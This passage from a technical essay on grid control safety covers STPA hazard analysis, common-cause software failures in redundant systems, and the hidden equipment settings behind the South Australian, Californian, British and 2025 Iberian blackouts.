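| Unsafe when given | Connects a coil when voltage is already low | Locks out a coil that the network needs |
| Too early or too late | Connects a coil after power stations have begun to trip | Overrides just after the program has already corrected the voltage, so the two corrections add up |
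| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Leaves a coil connected as demand rises in the morning | Leaves a lock on after the need has passed |

The last type of operator error leads to a scenario in which every device works. At 19:00 demand is heavy and voltage is low, so an operator locks a coil out of service. The shift changes at 22:00 and nobody releases the lock. At 03:00 demand is light and voltage is already high when a large factory disconnects. Voltage passes 420 kV and climbs by 1 kV per second, which leaves 20 seconds before the power stations trip.

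The program orders the locked coil into service, and the lock blocks the order as it should. But the program's designers did not know about the locks, so the program treats the coil as connected and waits 30 seconds for the voltage to settle. The designers added this delay to stop the program from switching coils back and forth. Ten seconds before the delay ends, a power station trips and stops absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rises faster.

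An analysis of failure modes would probably include a jammed coil switch, which has the same effect as a lock that operators forget to release. But it would rate the jam as rare, whereas operators might make that mistake every month.

The analysts can now work out how quickly the program must respond. Suppose readings arrive every six seconds, the program needs one second to choose a coil, and a switch needs two seconds to move. The program may not send its first order until seven seconds after voltage passes 420 kV. If it discovers the blocked order only from a later reading, a second coil may not be in service until 18 seconds have passed, which is too close to the limit. If the substation rejects the order at once, the second coil can be in service after about ten seconds. The analysis leads to these design requirements:

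- Substations report every lock to the program, which leaves locked coils out of its plans.
- A substation that blocks an order reports this immediately, and the program tries another coil without waiting.
- The operator's screen shows the measured position of each switch. The lamp at Three Mile Island showed only the command.
- An alarm reminds operators of each lock after two hours and at every shift change. The lock never releases itself, because a crew may be working on the coil.
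- If the readings are more than 12 seconds old, the program stops switching and alerts the operator.
- At each substation, a relay with its own voltage sensor connects an unlocked coil at 430 kV, even if the program has stopped.

The new relay is also a controller, so the analysts must add it to the diagram and repeat the later steps. For example, the relay could connect a coil at the same time as the program connects another, and the two coils together could pull the voltage too low.

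### How good is the evidence for STPA?

The most relevant comparison is a 2013 study of methods for analysing digital controls in nuclear plants, published by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit whose members are mostly utilities. According to Turner and colleagues, the study covered the two older methods as well as STPA, purpose graph analysis and HAZOP, in which a team uses guide words to imagine how a process might depart from its intended behaviour. EPRI judged how comprehensive, practical and cost-effective the methods were, and concluded that no single one was enough.

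*Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) presents a blind test of STPA on a nuclear plant's emergency cooling system. A steam turbine drives the pump, and a controller adjusts a valve to regulate the turbine's speed. In a real event, the system had malfunctioned although no component had failed. STPA identified the command to open the valve further as dangerous when the turbine was already running too fast. One possible cause it found was a switch on the steam valve enabling the controller too late.

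This result is impressive, but it is a single case from one of the method's developers, and his slides do not show how other methods did on the same design. The analysis listed many other possible causes, including failed sensors and corrupted signals. A longer list is more likely to include the right answer, so a fair comparison would also count the false leads and the hours spent on them.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored a larger trial, which Thomas (2021) describes in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*. Fifty-nine NRC staff took part in seminars and workshops. Groups of two to eight analysed two real systems with flaws that professional teams had missed and that had led to actual events. The groups learned of these flaws only after handing in their work. Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more gave the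 most consistent results.

The trial had no comparison group using fault trees on the same designs. Participants looked for design flaws in a limited exercise, with an expert available to answer questions about the method. They may have succeeded partly because they were capable people taking a fresh look at the designs.

Results from other industries are similar. Slides by Kim on subsea equipment summarise a study of a United States missile defence system that had already been through standard hazard analysis. Two people spent three months applying STPA to the system and found so many flaws that deployment had to wait six months for repairs. Japan's space agency applied STPA to an unmanned spacecraft and found every hazard in its earlier fault tree, plus others. STPA therefore probably finds hazards that the older methods miss, but nobody can yet say how many more it finds for the same effort.

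STPA also depends heavily on the analysts, who have to draw the right controllers and think of the right circumstances. An engineer who has never heard of a neighbour's separation scheme will leave it out. The NRC's staff raised the concern that they had no criteria for judging whether an STPA team was competent, and no guidance for reviewing a safety case that relied mainly on the team's work.

The method also has no natural stopping point, so a team stops when it runs out of time or ideas and cannot tell what share of the hazards it has found. In the invented example, ten coils, two commands and four types of unsafe action give 80 entries. Adding three yes-or-no conditions, such as heavy demand, old readings and an active lock, raises this to 640, before the analysts consider the operator or the relays. Turner and colleagues call the work tedious for a complex system.

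STPA also does not give probabilities. A utility with 50 dangerous scenarios and money to fix ten of them needs some idea of which are likely. *Risk-Informed Design* (Gibson, 2022) describes how EPRI addresses this with HAZCADS, a procedure that uses STPA to find dangerous commands and fault trees to estimate how much they matter. Combining the methods is sensible because STPA is not designed to show how individual components fail. However, the estimates also depend on whether backups fail independently.

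### When backups share a fault

Suppose a plant has two safety channels, either of which can shut it down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together with a probability of

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability becomes

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

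or about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. A third channel with the same shared weakness would reduce this by less than 1%. Halving the shared causes would nearly halve it.

Identical software is an obvious shared cause of failure. Unlike pumps, which wear out at different times, two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and will usually fail on the same input. In 2003, FirstEnergy's backup server took over the alarm program in its stalled state, so the backup restored nothing. One possible remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority. Predictions of its benefits assumed that the programs would fail independently.

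John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each independently write a program for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

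Six programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there.

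According to the paper's tables, one program failed on average about 700 of the million tests, while two programs chosen at random failed together on about 13. Adding a second program therefore cut failures by a factor of more than 50. The theory behind N-version programming, which assumes that programs fail independently, predicted a factor of about 1,900.

The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misstating the work. The main result is hard to dismiss, because one counterexample is enough to show that separate teams do not guarantee independence, but it does not establish how far programs share faults in other applications.

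Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, now that language models have made code easy to produce. Versions from a single model may well share its misconceptions, so developers should measure how often the versions fail together.

Writing a second version of a program also adds software to manage the two versions. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the part that managed the redundancy, and none came from the much simpler control software.

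### How the American nuclear regulator treats digital controls

The NRC treats software as a possible common cause of failure. Under a 1993 policy, applicants had to consider what would happen if a software fault disabled every channel of a digital safety system at once. If the plant would then lose a safety function, they had to provide a different way to perform it. They also had to give operators displays and manual controls that did not depend on the safety computer.

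In 2022 the NRC's staff asked for more flexibility. Dorman (2022), then the agency's executive director for operations, proposed in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* letting applicants use estimates of risk to justify their designs, which in some cases could mean having no diverse automatic backup. The agency released the commissioners' decision in May 2023. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* still requires applicants to analyse each common-cause failure they postulate, but they may use realistic calculations, estimates of risk, or both. The depth of the analysis must match the system's importance to risk. The agency revised its guidance for reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), to reflect the new policy.

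This change increases reliance on estimates of how often software fails, which are difficult to make. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability. As a rule of thumb, if a system runs for n hours without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n per hour. To demonstrate a rate below one per billion hours, a single machine would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years.

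Gibson offers contrary evidence from EPRI, which found no common-cause failures in the basic software of certified industrial controllers over more than 2 billion combined hours of operation. By the same rule of thumb, the rate of such failures would be below about 1.5 per billion hours. EPRI also found no event in which using two different makes of controller would have prevented a common-cause software failure.

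That is a strong record for the basic software, which thousands of customers use. It is weaker evidence for the reliability of the instructions that engineers write for a particular plant, which Gibson describes as less mature. Hidden faults, such as the race condition in FirstEnergy's alarm software, can also appear in rare conditions that hours of quiet operation do not test. The NRC's flexibility is therefore easier to justify for the controller itself than for the plant-specific instructions. Adding a second make of controller would not help if both received the same mistaken instructions.

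### Loosening the coupling

Since analysis will always miss something, designers also try to limit how far a fault can spread, as Perrow recommended. A backup is most useful when it measures something different from the main system or works on a different principle. Taum Sauk lacked a spillway, which would have been a backup of this kind.

Two diverse programs can also check each other. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed, and an Airbus A310 flap control that disconnected itself and left the crew to use backup procedures. Both designs depend on a safe state, such as a stopped train. A grid has to keep running, so a generator that disconnects because its two programs disagree protects itself but leaves the rest of the grid short of power. It may be safer for the generator to hold its last setting for a few seconds and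 alert the operator, provided that a simple relay still protects the equipment.

Islanding divides a grid into separate parts so that a disturbance in one cannot reach the others. Each island must balance its own supply and demand, and it has less inertia than the whole grid. Suppose a 60 Hz island has 3,000 MVA of connected machines, an inertia constant of 4 seconds and a shortage of 600 MW. Frequency then falls by

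60 × 600 / (2 × 4 × 3,000) = 1.5 Hz per second

and reaches 57 Hz after two seconds. Automatic equipment has to disconnect about the right amount of load before then. In 2011 San Diego's island lasted only 17 seconds. Islanding therefore loosens the coupling between regions but tightens it within each one. It works best where engineers have chosen the boundaries in advance to match local generation with local demand.

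Manual fallback helps only when people have enough time and can see what they are doing, which the staff at Callide could not. A manual control therefore needs its own power supply and measurements. Staff also need regular practice with it, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. In the invented voltage example, a grid operator could switch the program off for one quiet shift a month and let its staff control the coils by hand.

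## Equipment settings that grid operators did not know, 2016 to 2022

A hazard analysis can only cover the controllers analysts know about. In South Australia, California and Great Britain, grid operators learned of some important settings only after wind farms, solar plants or small generators had dropped out together. All the settings were fixed logic, and many were a single number. They belonged to other companies, and even the equipment's owners may not have known some of them.

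### How an inverter decides whether to stay connected

Magnetic forces keep a conventional generator in step with the grid, but an inverter needs software to stay in step. According to FERC (2026), most inverters on American wind, solar and battery plants are "grid-following", meaning they track the grid's voltage and react within milliseconds. A routine called a phase-locked loop speeds up or slows down an internal clock until it matches the voltage wave. The inverter then uses the clock's speed as its measurement of the grid's frequency.

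This reading can be badly wrong during a fault. A short circuit can suddenly shift the voltage wave by an angle Δθ while the grid's generators go on turning at almost the same speed. If the inverter averages its reading over a time T, the shift adds an error of

Δf = Δθ / (360° × T)

On a 60 Hz grid, if an inverter averages its frequency measurement over one cycle (1/60 of a second), a backward phase shift of 18 degrees causes an error of −3 Hz, so the inverter reads 57 Hz. Averaging over ten cycles reduces the error to 0.3 Hz but makes the inverter slower to detect a real fall in frequency.

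The software compares frequency and voltage with its settings and puts the inverter in one of three modes, which NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) describes. In continuous operation, the inverter feeds current into the grid. In momentary cessation, it stays connected but stops the current, typically because voltage is below 90% or above 110% of normal, and resumes soon after voltage recovers. In the third mode, the inverter trips and usually waits about five minutes before returning to service.

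Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance of voltage or frequency. The term caused confusion because some manufacturers counted a pause in output as riding through and grid operators did not.

One small plant's settings hardly affect a grid, but many plants can react together because manufacturers sell many devices with the same default settings and a fault disturbs the voltage over a wide area at once. In Britain in 2019, about 2,000 MW of small generators had relays that disconnected them if frequency changed by more than 0.125 Hz per second, according to the *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by National Grid ESO, the company that ran the transmission grid. Each relay was there to stop its generator from feeding a section of local network that had been disconnected from the main grid.

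Together, the relays had the same effect as a single 2,000 MW power station set to shut down when frequency fell too fast, which is when the grid most needs power. The largest single loss that ESO normally planned for was 1,260 MW. Relays on about 8,500 MW of other small generators responded to a sudden shift of more than six degrees in the voltage wave, although a fault would trigger only the relays near it. ESO knew about both settings and planned around them, but neither ESO nor the local network companies could see in real time what the small generators were doing.

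### South Australia and the turbines that counted

On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, wind farms were supplying 883 MW of South Australia's 1,826 MW of demand. Gas plants supplied 330 MW, and two links to neighbouring Victoria supplied the rest. Then tornadoes struck transmission lines about 170 km apart. AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) reports five faults in 87 seconds, which caused six voltage dips.

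The turbines could withstand each voltage dip, and they kept running through the early ones. But most of the turbines also had a counter that AEMO did not know about. If more than a preset number of dips occurred within two minutes, the turbine disconnected, stopped generating or reduced its output.

| Dips allowed in two minutes | Wind farms | Dips the turbines counted | Output before the last dips (MW) | Output seven seconds later (MW) |
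|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Five | 3 | 226 | 28 |
| 5 | Three | 6 | 191 | −3 |
| 10 | Waterloo | 6 | 97 | 71, in a normal brief reduction |

A ninth wind farm had no such limit but lost its output because its turbines stopped supplying current at each dip and were slow to restore it. The nine farms lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds. About 40 MW of that was lost for other reasons, such as turbines shutting down in high wind.

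Power from Victoria immediately replaced the missing output. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm cut back, a relay opened the larger link because the flow on it was too high, and South Australia lost another 900 MW. Relays that cut off customers to save the grid needed 0.15 to 0.25 seconds to act, and frequency fell from 49 Hz to below 47 Hz before they could do much. All 850,000 customers in the state lost power 90 seconds after the first fault. Most had it back by midnight, and the last on 11 October.

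AEMO's simulations indicate that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept generating. The turbines' owners had given AEMO computer models for such simulations, but the models left out the counter. AEMO's other checks also missed it. AEMO usually studied single severe faults, and it judged real turbines by how they behaved in past faults, which had never occurred so close together. Testing the turbines directly would have required deliberately short-circuiting a live grid.

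AEMO restricted the affected wind farms' output from 3 October and lifted the restriction as their owners raised the limits on how many voltage dips the turbines would ride through. The turbines could evidently withstand more dips than their original settings allowed, which suggests that those settings were cautious defaults, chosen by people who had little reason to think about the whole state's supply. Data centres have since turned out to use similar counters for voltage dips.

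The state also had too little inertia, so AEMO began to require a minimum number of conventional generators and to limit imports, so that losing the main link would not make frequency fall faster than 3 Hz per second. At that rate, the drop from 49 to 47 Hz takes two-thirds of a second, which gives the load-shedding relays time to act.

### California and the frequency that never fell

Six weeks before the South Australian blackout, inverters in southern California reacted to a false reading of low frequency. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused a short circuit between two conductors of a 500 kV line. Protection relays cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds and no solar plant lost its connection to the grid, but nearly 1,200 MW of solar output was lost. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) reports that 26 solar developments were affected, with inverters from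 ten manufacturers.

About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that measured a frequency below 57 Hz, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. The fault had shifted and distorted the voltage wave, and the inverters were set to trip if a low reading lasted just 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle. When manufacturers played recordings of the fault into their inverters, one model produced readings close to the 57 Hz limit.

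The 10-millisecond setting came partly from NERC's reliability standard, which had a table that listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 Hz. The table marked the point beyond which a generator was allowed to disconnect to protect itself, but manufacturers thought it had to. About 450 MW more was lost when inverters paused their output because of low voltage, then took about two minutes to return to full output. Their manufacturers thought the standard banned tripping but allowed a pause. Another 100 MW or so tripped for reasons the manufacturers couldn't explain at the time.

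Solar developers also faced conflicting rules. Electrical codes required them to buy inverters certified under a standard for small generators on local networks. That standard favoured quick disconnection, to prevent a generator from energising an isolated piece of network. When a large solar plant disconnected quickly during a transmission fault, it made the fault worse.

The loss of solar output left no customers without power, because frequency stayed well above the level at which load shedding starts. But the local utility and the California grid operator found ten more such losses by May 2017. The manufacturer of the inverters that had misread frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before tripping on a low reading. Pausing on low voltage was harder to fix. One manufacturer said that about 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying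 current, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business. NERC's simulations suggested that a single fault could make up to 7,200 MW of inverters pause.

NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report* describes how solar plants in California dropped out again after two ordinary line faults. Similar losses occurred near Odessa, Texas, in 2021 and 2022. Correcting one setting after an event evidently did not reveal the others.

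### Great Britain and one stroke of lightning

At 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London. Relays cleared the fault in 74 milliseconds, and the line was back in service 20 seconds later. The *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), by Britain's grid operator, ESO, and the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by its energy regulator, Ofgem, reconstruct what happened during those 20 seconds.

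| Time | What stopped generating | Loss (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33 | Small generators, after a shift in the voltage wave | 150 | 150 |
| 16:52:33 | Most of the Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| 16:52:34 | The steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant | 244 | 1,131 |
| 16:52:34 | Small generators, because frequency was falling too fast | 350 | 1,481 |
| 16:53:31 | A gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 | 1,691 |
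| About 16:53:40 | Small generators, because frequency had reached 49 Hz | 200 | 1,891 |

ESO had reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW. These stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz, and it was starting to recover when the gas turbine tripped. At 48.8 Hz, relays on the local networks cut off about 1.1 million customers, who had been using roughly 930 MW. This reduced the load on the transmission grid by only about 350 MW, because some 550 MW of small generation went offline at the same time. Frequency was back to normal within five minutes, and every customer had power again within 45 minutes.

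At Little Barford, three sensors measured the speed of the steam turbine. Just after the lightning strike, their readings differed by more than the control system allowed, so it shut the turbine down. Steam pressure then rose, which automatically shut down one gas turbine, and staff stopped the other by hand. By January 2020 nobody had established why the readings had differed.

ESO had never seen small generators disconnect at 49 Hz and did not expect it. Ofgem suggests that some owners had failed to update their relays after a 2010 rule change. It also received information that some inverters may contain manufacturer settings that neither the network companies nor the owners could see. Ofgem estimates that small generators lost 1,300 to 1,500 MW of output over the whole event, about as much as Hornsea and Little Barford lost together.

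ESO called the near-simultaneous failure of the two large plants "extremely rare and unexpected" and argued that its security standard covered one loss at a time, not three. It was right about the standard, but the argument is a weak account of the risk because a single lightning strike set off all three losses. Ofgem also found that a different fault that afternoon, on a line with two circuits in Yorkshire, could have removed at least 1,600 MW once small generators had reacted. It did not find that ESO had broken any rule in a way that contributed to the blackout. The owners of Hornsea and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million into an energy fund.

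The worst disruption was on the railways, and most of it was unrelated to the power cuts. About 60 Siemens trains on lines around London shut down when frequency fell below 49 Hz, even though their overhead lines still had power. The train operator, Govia Thameslink Railway, had understood that they would run for short periods at 48.5 Hz.

Drivers could normally restart such a train in about ten minutes by disconnecting and reconnecting its battery, but a recent software version had removed this option for trains in "permanent lockout". The operator counted about 30 trains that had the new software and needed a technician with a laptop, while Ofgem counted 22 locked-out trains. Only 17 technicians were available at first. Siemens said that a drop in frequency should never have caused a permanent lockout. Rail companies cancelled 371 services entirely and 220 in part.

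### What a sealed model can reveal

Grid operators try to discover this kind of behaviour in advance with computer models of each plant. Manufacturers often supply the model of a controller as a "black box", a compiled file that simulation software can run but engineers cannot read, because a competitor could copy readable control code. A compiled file can also contain the same code as the real device, which makes it more accurate than a simplified version written as equations. A grid operator that insisted on readable models might therefore get less accurate ones.

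Engineers can apply any voltage or frequency to a black box and record the response, or connect it to a model of the grid and simulate a fault. They can feed in small ripples at many frequencies to find those at which it might amplify an oscillation. But they can't read its limits and counters, or easily tell whether the plant is running the same version with the same settings.

Testing reveals a hidden rule only if a test includes the input that triggers it. Testing ten depths of voltage dip at ten durations each takes 100 runs for a single dip, but a trillion (100⁶) for every sequence of six. Equipment that tolerates five dips but not a sixth would pass all 100 single-dip tests. An engineer who suspected such a limit could find it with one run of six identical dips, but only if the model included the limit, which the models in South Australia did not.

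A written list of every condition under which a controller will pause, trip or change mode would therefore add a lot to a sealed model, and the manufacturer could provide it without disclosing the code. But the list would be complete only if the manufacturer remembered everything, including settings that its own engineers regard as internal details.

### Controllers that are stable alone but not together

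Some dangerous behaviour appears on no such list because it arises from several controllers acting together. For example, a device might correct voltage in steps that each remove 80% of the error it measures. If voltage starts 10 kV too high, the error shrinks to 2 kV, then to 0.4 kV. But if three of these devices at the same place each act as if they were alone, together they correct 240% of the error, so voltage goes from 10 kV too high to 14 kV too low, then to almost 20 kV too high.

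For N devices that each remove a fraction a of the error, the error after each step is

new error = (1 − N × a) × old error

and it dies away only if N × a is less than 2. The fraction a also depends on the grid. When lines are out of service or few conventional generators are running, the same change in reactive power moves voltage further, so a rises. Engineers call this a weak grid. A controller that passed its tests on a strong grid may oscillate on a weak one with no change to its settings.

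The Hornsea wind farm's turbines stood 120 km off the coast, and separate equipment onshore adjusted reactive power to steady the voltage. When the lightning struck, the onshore equipment supplied reactive power to support the grid, as it should. The wind farm then swung to absorbing more than 300 megavolt-amperes reactive, back to supplying, and again to absorbing about 560. Its active power fell from 799 MW to 400, returned to 799 and finally fell to 62, all in about a third of a second. ESO published these measurements in a report by Ørsted, the company that ran the wind farm.

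During the last swing, voltage on the cables between the turbines fell from 34 kV to about 20 kV. To maintain full power, the turbines needed about 1.7 times the normal current (34 / 20). Their protection systems shut them down to prevent damage.

According to ESO, the turbine controllers ran on the manufacturer's standard settings. Ofgem found that they had reacted wrongly to the changing voltage, while the onshore equipment had worked as expected. The onshore and turbine controls then became unstable together. The wind farm's own network was weak because a transformer and an offshore cable were out of service.

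Ten minutes before the lightning, a voltage change of just 2% had set off a similar oscillation, which died away. Ørsted and the manufacturer had also found problems in simulations of the farm at its full planned 1,200 MW, though not at 800 MW. They had not discussed these problems with ESO. They had scheduled a software update for 13 August and installed it on the 10th, the day after the blackout.

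All of this happened inside one wind farm, whose owner could in principle have studied both sets of controls. Neighbouring plants usually have different owners and manufacturers, so only the grid operator can simulate them together, and its models of them may all be sealed. Voltage control also failed across many plants in Spain in April 2025.

### Ride-through and modelling rules in 2026

Britain first dealt with the relays on small generators. It had already banned the type that responds to a shift in the voltage wave for generators connected after 1 February 2018. In 2019 the industry began a programme, expected to last about three years, to raise the limit on the rate of frequency change for older generators from 0.125 to 1 Hz per second, so that their relays would tolerate a fall in frequency eight times as fast. Siemens developed software to let trains restart on their own once frequency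 recovered.

In the United States, FERC ordered NERC in 2023 to write new standards for plants with inverters. FERC approved the one on ride-through, PRC-029-1, but NERC was revising it by the summer of 2026, ten years after the Blue Cut fire. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) reports that the revised version passed its final industry ballot on 7 August and that three days later NERC issued guidance on enforcement discretion for the original version.

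The modelling requirements are further along. In February 2026, FERC approved five standards on data and models. Plant owners must supply models of their inverters, and planners may accept standard published models, custom ones or both. Planners must compare their model of the grid with its real behaviour at least once every 24 months. A related standard, PRC-028-1, covers the recording equipment that makes these comparisons possible.

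These rules would help with a fault like the one in California, where a recording would quickly show that the real plant had disconnected while its model stayed connected. They would help less with a fault counter like South Australia's, because a comparison every two years would reveal it only if the grid happened to have had several faults within two minutes.

Many grid studies also use models that average voltage over a cycle, which is much faster to compute but leaves out the distortion that the Californian inverters misread. Electromagnetic transient models simulate the wave itself, in steps of a few millionths of a second. NERC had a project to write these models into its standards, but Henry lists it as on hold in August 2026.

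## The Spanish and Portuguese blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. The day was mild and sunny, without the tornadoes or lightning that had started the South Australian and British failures. Voltage rose until protective equipment began to disconnect power plants, and each disconnection raised the voltage further. All the equipment that investigators have blamed ran on fixed logic.

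ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel describes the event as Europe's first overvoltage blackout and stresses that it does not assign liability, according to ENTSO-E's briefing on the report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the panel, but its members also included staff of Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, and of CNMC, the Spanish regulator, according to the list in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Both organizations had a stake in the findings.

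### Oscillations, and a cure that raised the voltage

Wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity, much of it in the south-west. According to Janusz Bialek's slides *Iberian blackout* (2026), only ten conventional plants were adjusting their reactive power to control voltage, and most were in the centre and north, too far away to have much effect on voltage in the south-west.

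From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage in Iberia swung back and forth about once every 1.6 seconds (0.63 Hz). The panel traced this to unstable inverter controls in one area of southern Spain, and Bialek attributes it to a malfunction at an unnamed solar plant. From 12:19 to 12:22, Iberia's generators swung against those of eastern Europe more slowly, about once every five seconds. Engineers have known about this slower swing for years, and it tends to appear when the lines between regions are weak or heavily loaded.

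Under an agreed protocol, operators in Spain and France reconnected ten 400 kV lines to strengthen the network and reduced solar output in the south to cut exports to France. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage had dipped during the swings.

All three measures raised the voltage afterwards. A transmission line produces a roughly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of its current:

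net reactive output = production − k × I²

Suppose a line produces 60 megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar) and absorbs 60 at its usual current. At half that current it absorbs only 15, so it feeds a surplus of 45 Mvar into the grid. Reconnecting lines spread the same flow across more lines, and cutting exports reduced the total flow, so each line carried less current.

The panel judged that the measures had worked, because the oscillations died away and voltage settled within its normal range. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which predates the final report, is less favourable. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish utilities with plants involved in the dispute, paid for the review. EPRI points out that a protocol for natural oscillations may not work on one driven by a faulty controller, which operators need to find and disconnect. It also asks why nobody started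 hydroelectric plants, which other grids often use to damp oscillations. The question is a good one regardless of the funding, because Spanish rules required hydroelectric plants to control voltage as well.

### Solar and wind plants at a fixed power factor

Spanish rules told most renewable plants to keep a fixed power factor, the ratio of active power to apparent power (cos φ in the formulas for active and reactive power). Once that ratio is fixed, so is the ratio of reactive to active power:

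Q = P × tan(arccos(power factor))

At a power factor of 0.98, the multiplier is 0.203. A plant producing 100 MW therefore absorbs about 20 Mvar, and at 50 MW it absorbs about 10. Cutting its output in half leaves 10 Mvar more on the grid, which raises the voltage. The plant reduces its absorption this way even when voltage is already dangerously high, because the formula does not include voltage.

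Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this alone removed about 100 Mvar of absorption. According to EPRI, some plants had been changing their output quickly that morning as the market price moved above and below zero. Spain had shortened its intraday trading intervals from an hour to 15 minutes the month before and set no general limit on how fast a plant could change its output. In Spain such jumps also changed the voltage, whereas on a grid where renewable plants control voltage they mostly affect the balance of supply and demand.

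According to EPRI, almost every other grid with many renewable plants stopped using fixed power factors 10 to 20 years ago. Portugal requires its wind and solar plants to help control voltage, and no plant there disconnected until after 12:33:18, when the Spanish cascade was well under way. The trouble began in Spain, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the voltage rule mattered more than the type of plant.

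### From the first trip to the blackout

| Time | Event | Generation lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting wind and solar plants | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia starts to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | |
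| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip, which separates Iberia from the continental grid | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | |

In the minute before the Granada trip, another 208 MW of small wind and solar generation had dropped, for reasons the panel could not establish. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that net demand on local networks also rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar inverters switched themselves off when voltage got too high.

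The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar, which was more absorption than the whole 500 MW reduction had removed. When they disconnected, voltage rose at neighbouring plants, whose relays then tripped them, removing more absorption. Less power flowed out of the south-west, so the lines there absorbed less too.

By then Iberia was also short of active power, so its generators slowed and lost synchronism with those in France. Relays opened the lines between the two, as they should in that situation. Within seconds, the grid across mainland Spain and Portugal had collapsed.

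### Why the defences did not hold

Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than Spanish rules required. EPRI explains that a plant complied if 75% of its five-minute readings in each hour were acceptable, so it could miss its target for 15 minutes in every hour. The rule did not specify how fast a plant had to respond, and a plant that fell short faced no penalty. The panel found that several large generators failed to meet even this lenient standard, some of them apparently running on manufacturers' default settings.

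Reactors could have absorbed the surplus, but operators switched them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some of it during the oscillations. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, and notes that such rapid switching can change the grid faster than the security software, which typically runs every five or ten minutes, can assess it. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

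Spain's voltage rules also left little safety margin. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV networks below 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the grid could be within its limit but no more than 5 kV below the level at which generators could disconnect en masse. A 420 kV limit would have left a margin of 15 or 20 kV.

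Many relays tripped even sooner. Some had thresholds below the required level, and others tripped instantly on a brief spike. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements. Other settings met the requirements but were still wrong for the grid. The final report, in a passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026), states that some owners said they had no recordings of their own plants' disconnections, so the number of bad settings may be higher.

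The last defence was automatic load shedding, which started when frequency fell. The panel found that it worked as designed, but engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers raises voltage, because it reduces the load on the lines and removes motors that absorb reactive power. That would have helped in Ohio in 2003, where voltage was falling. In Spain, where voltage was already too high, load shedding countered the fall in frequency but raised voltage further, and Bialek thinks it caused more plants to trip.

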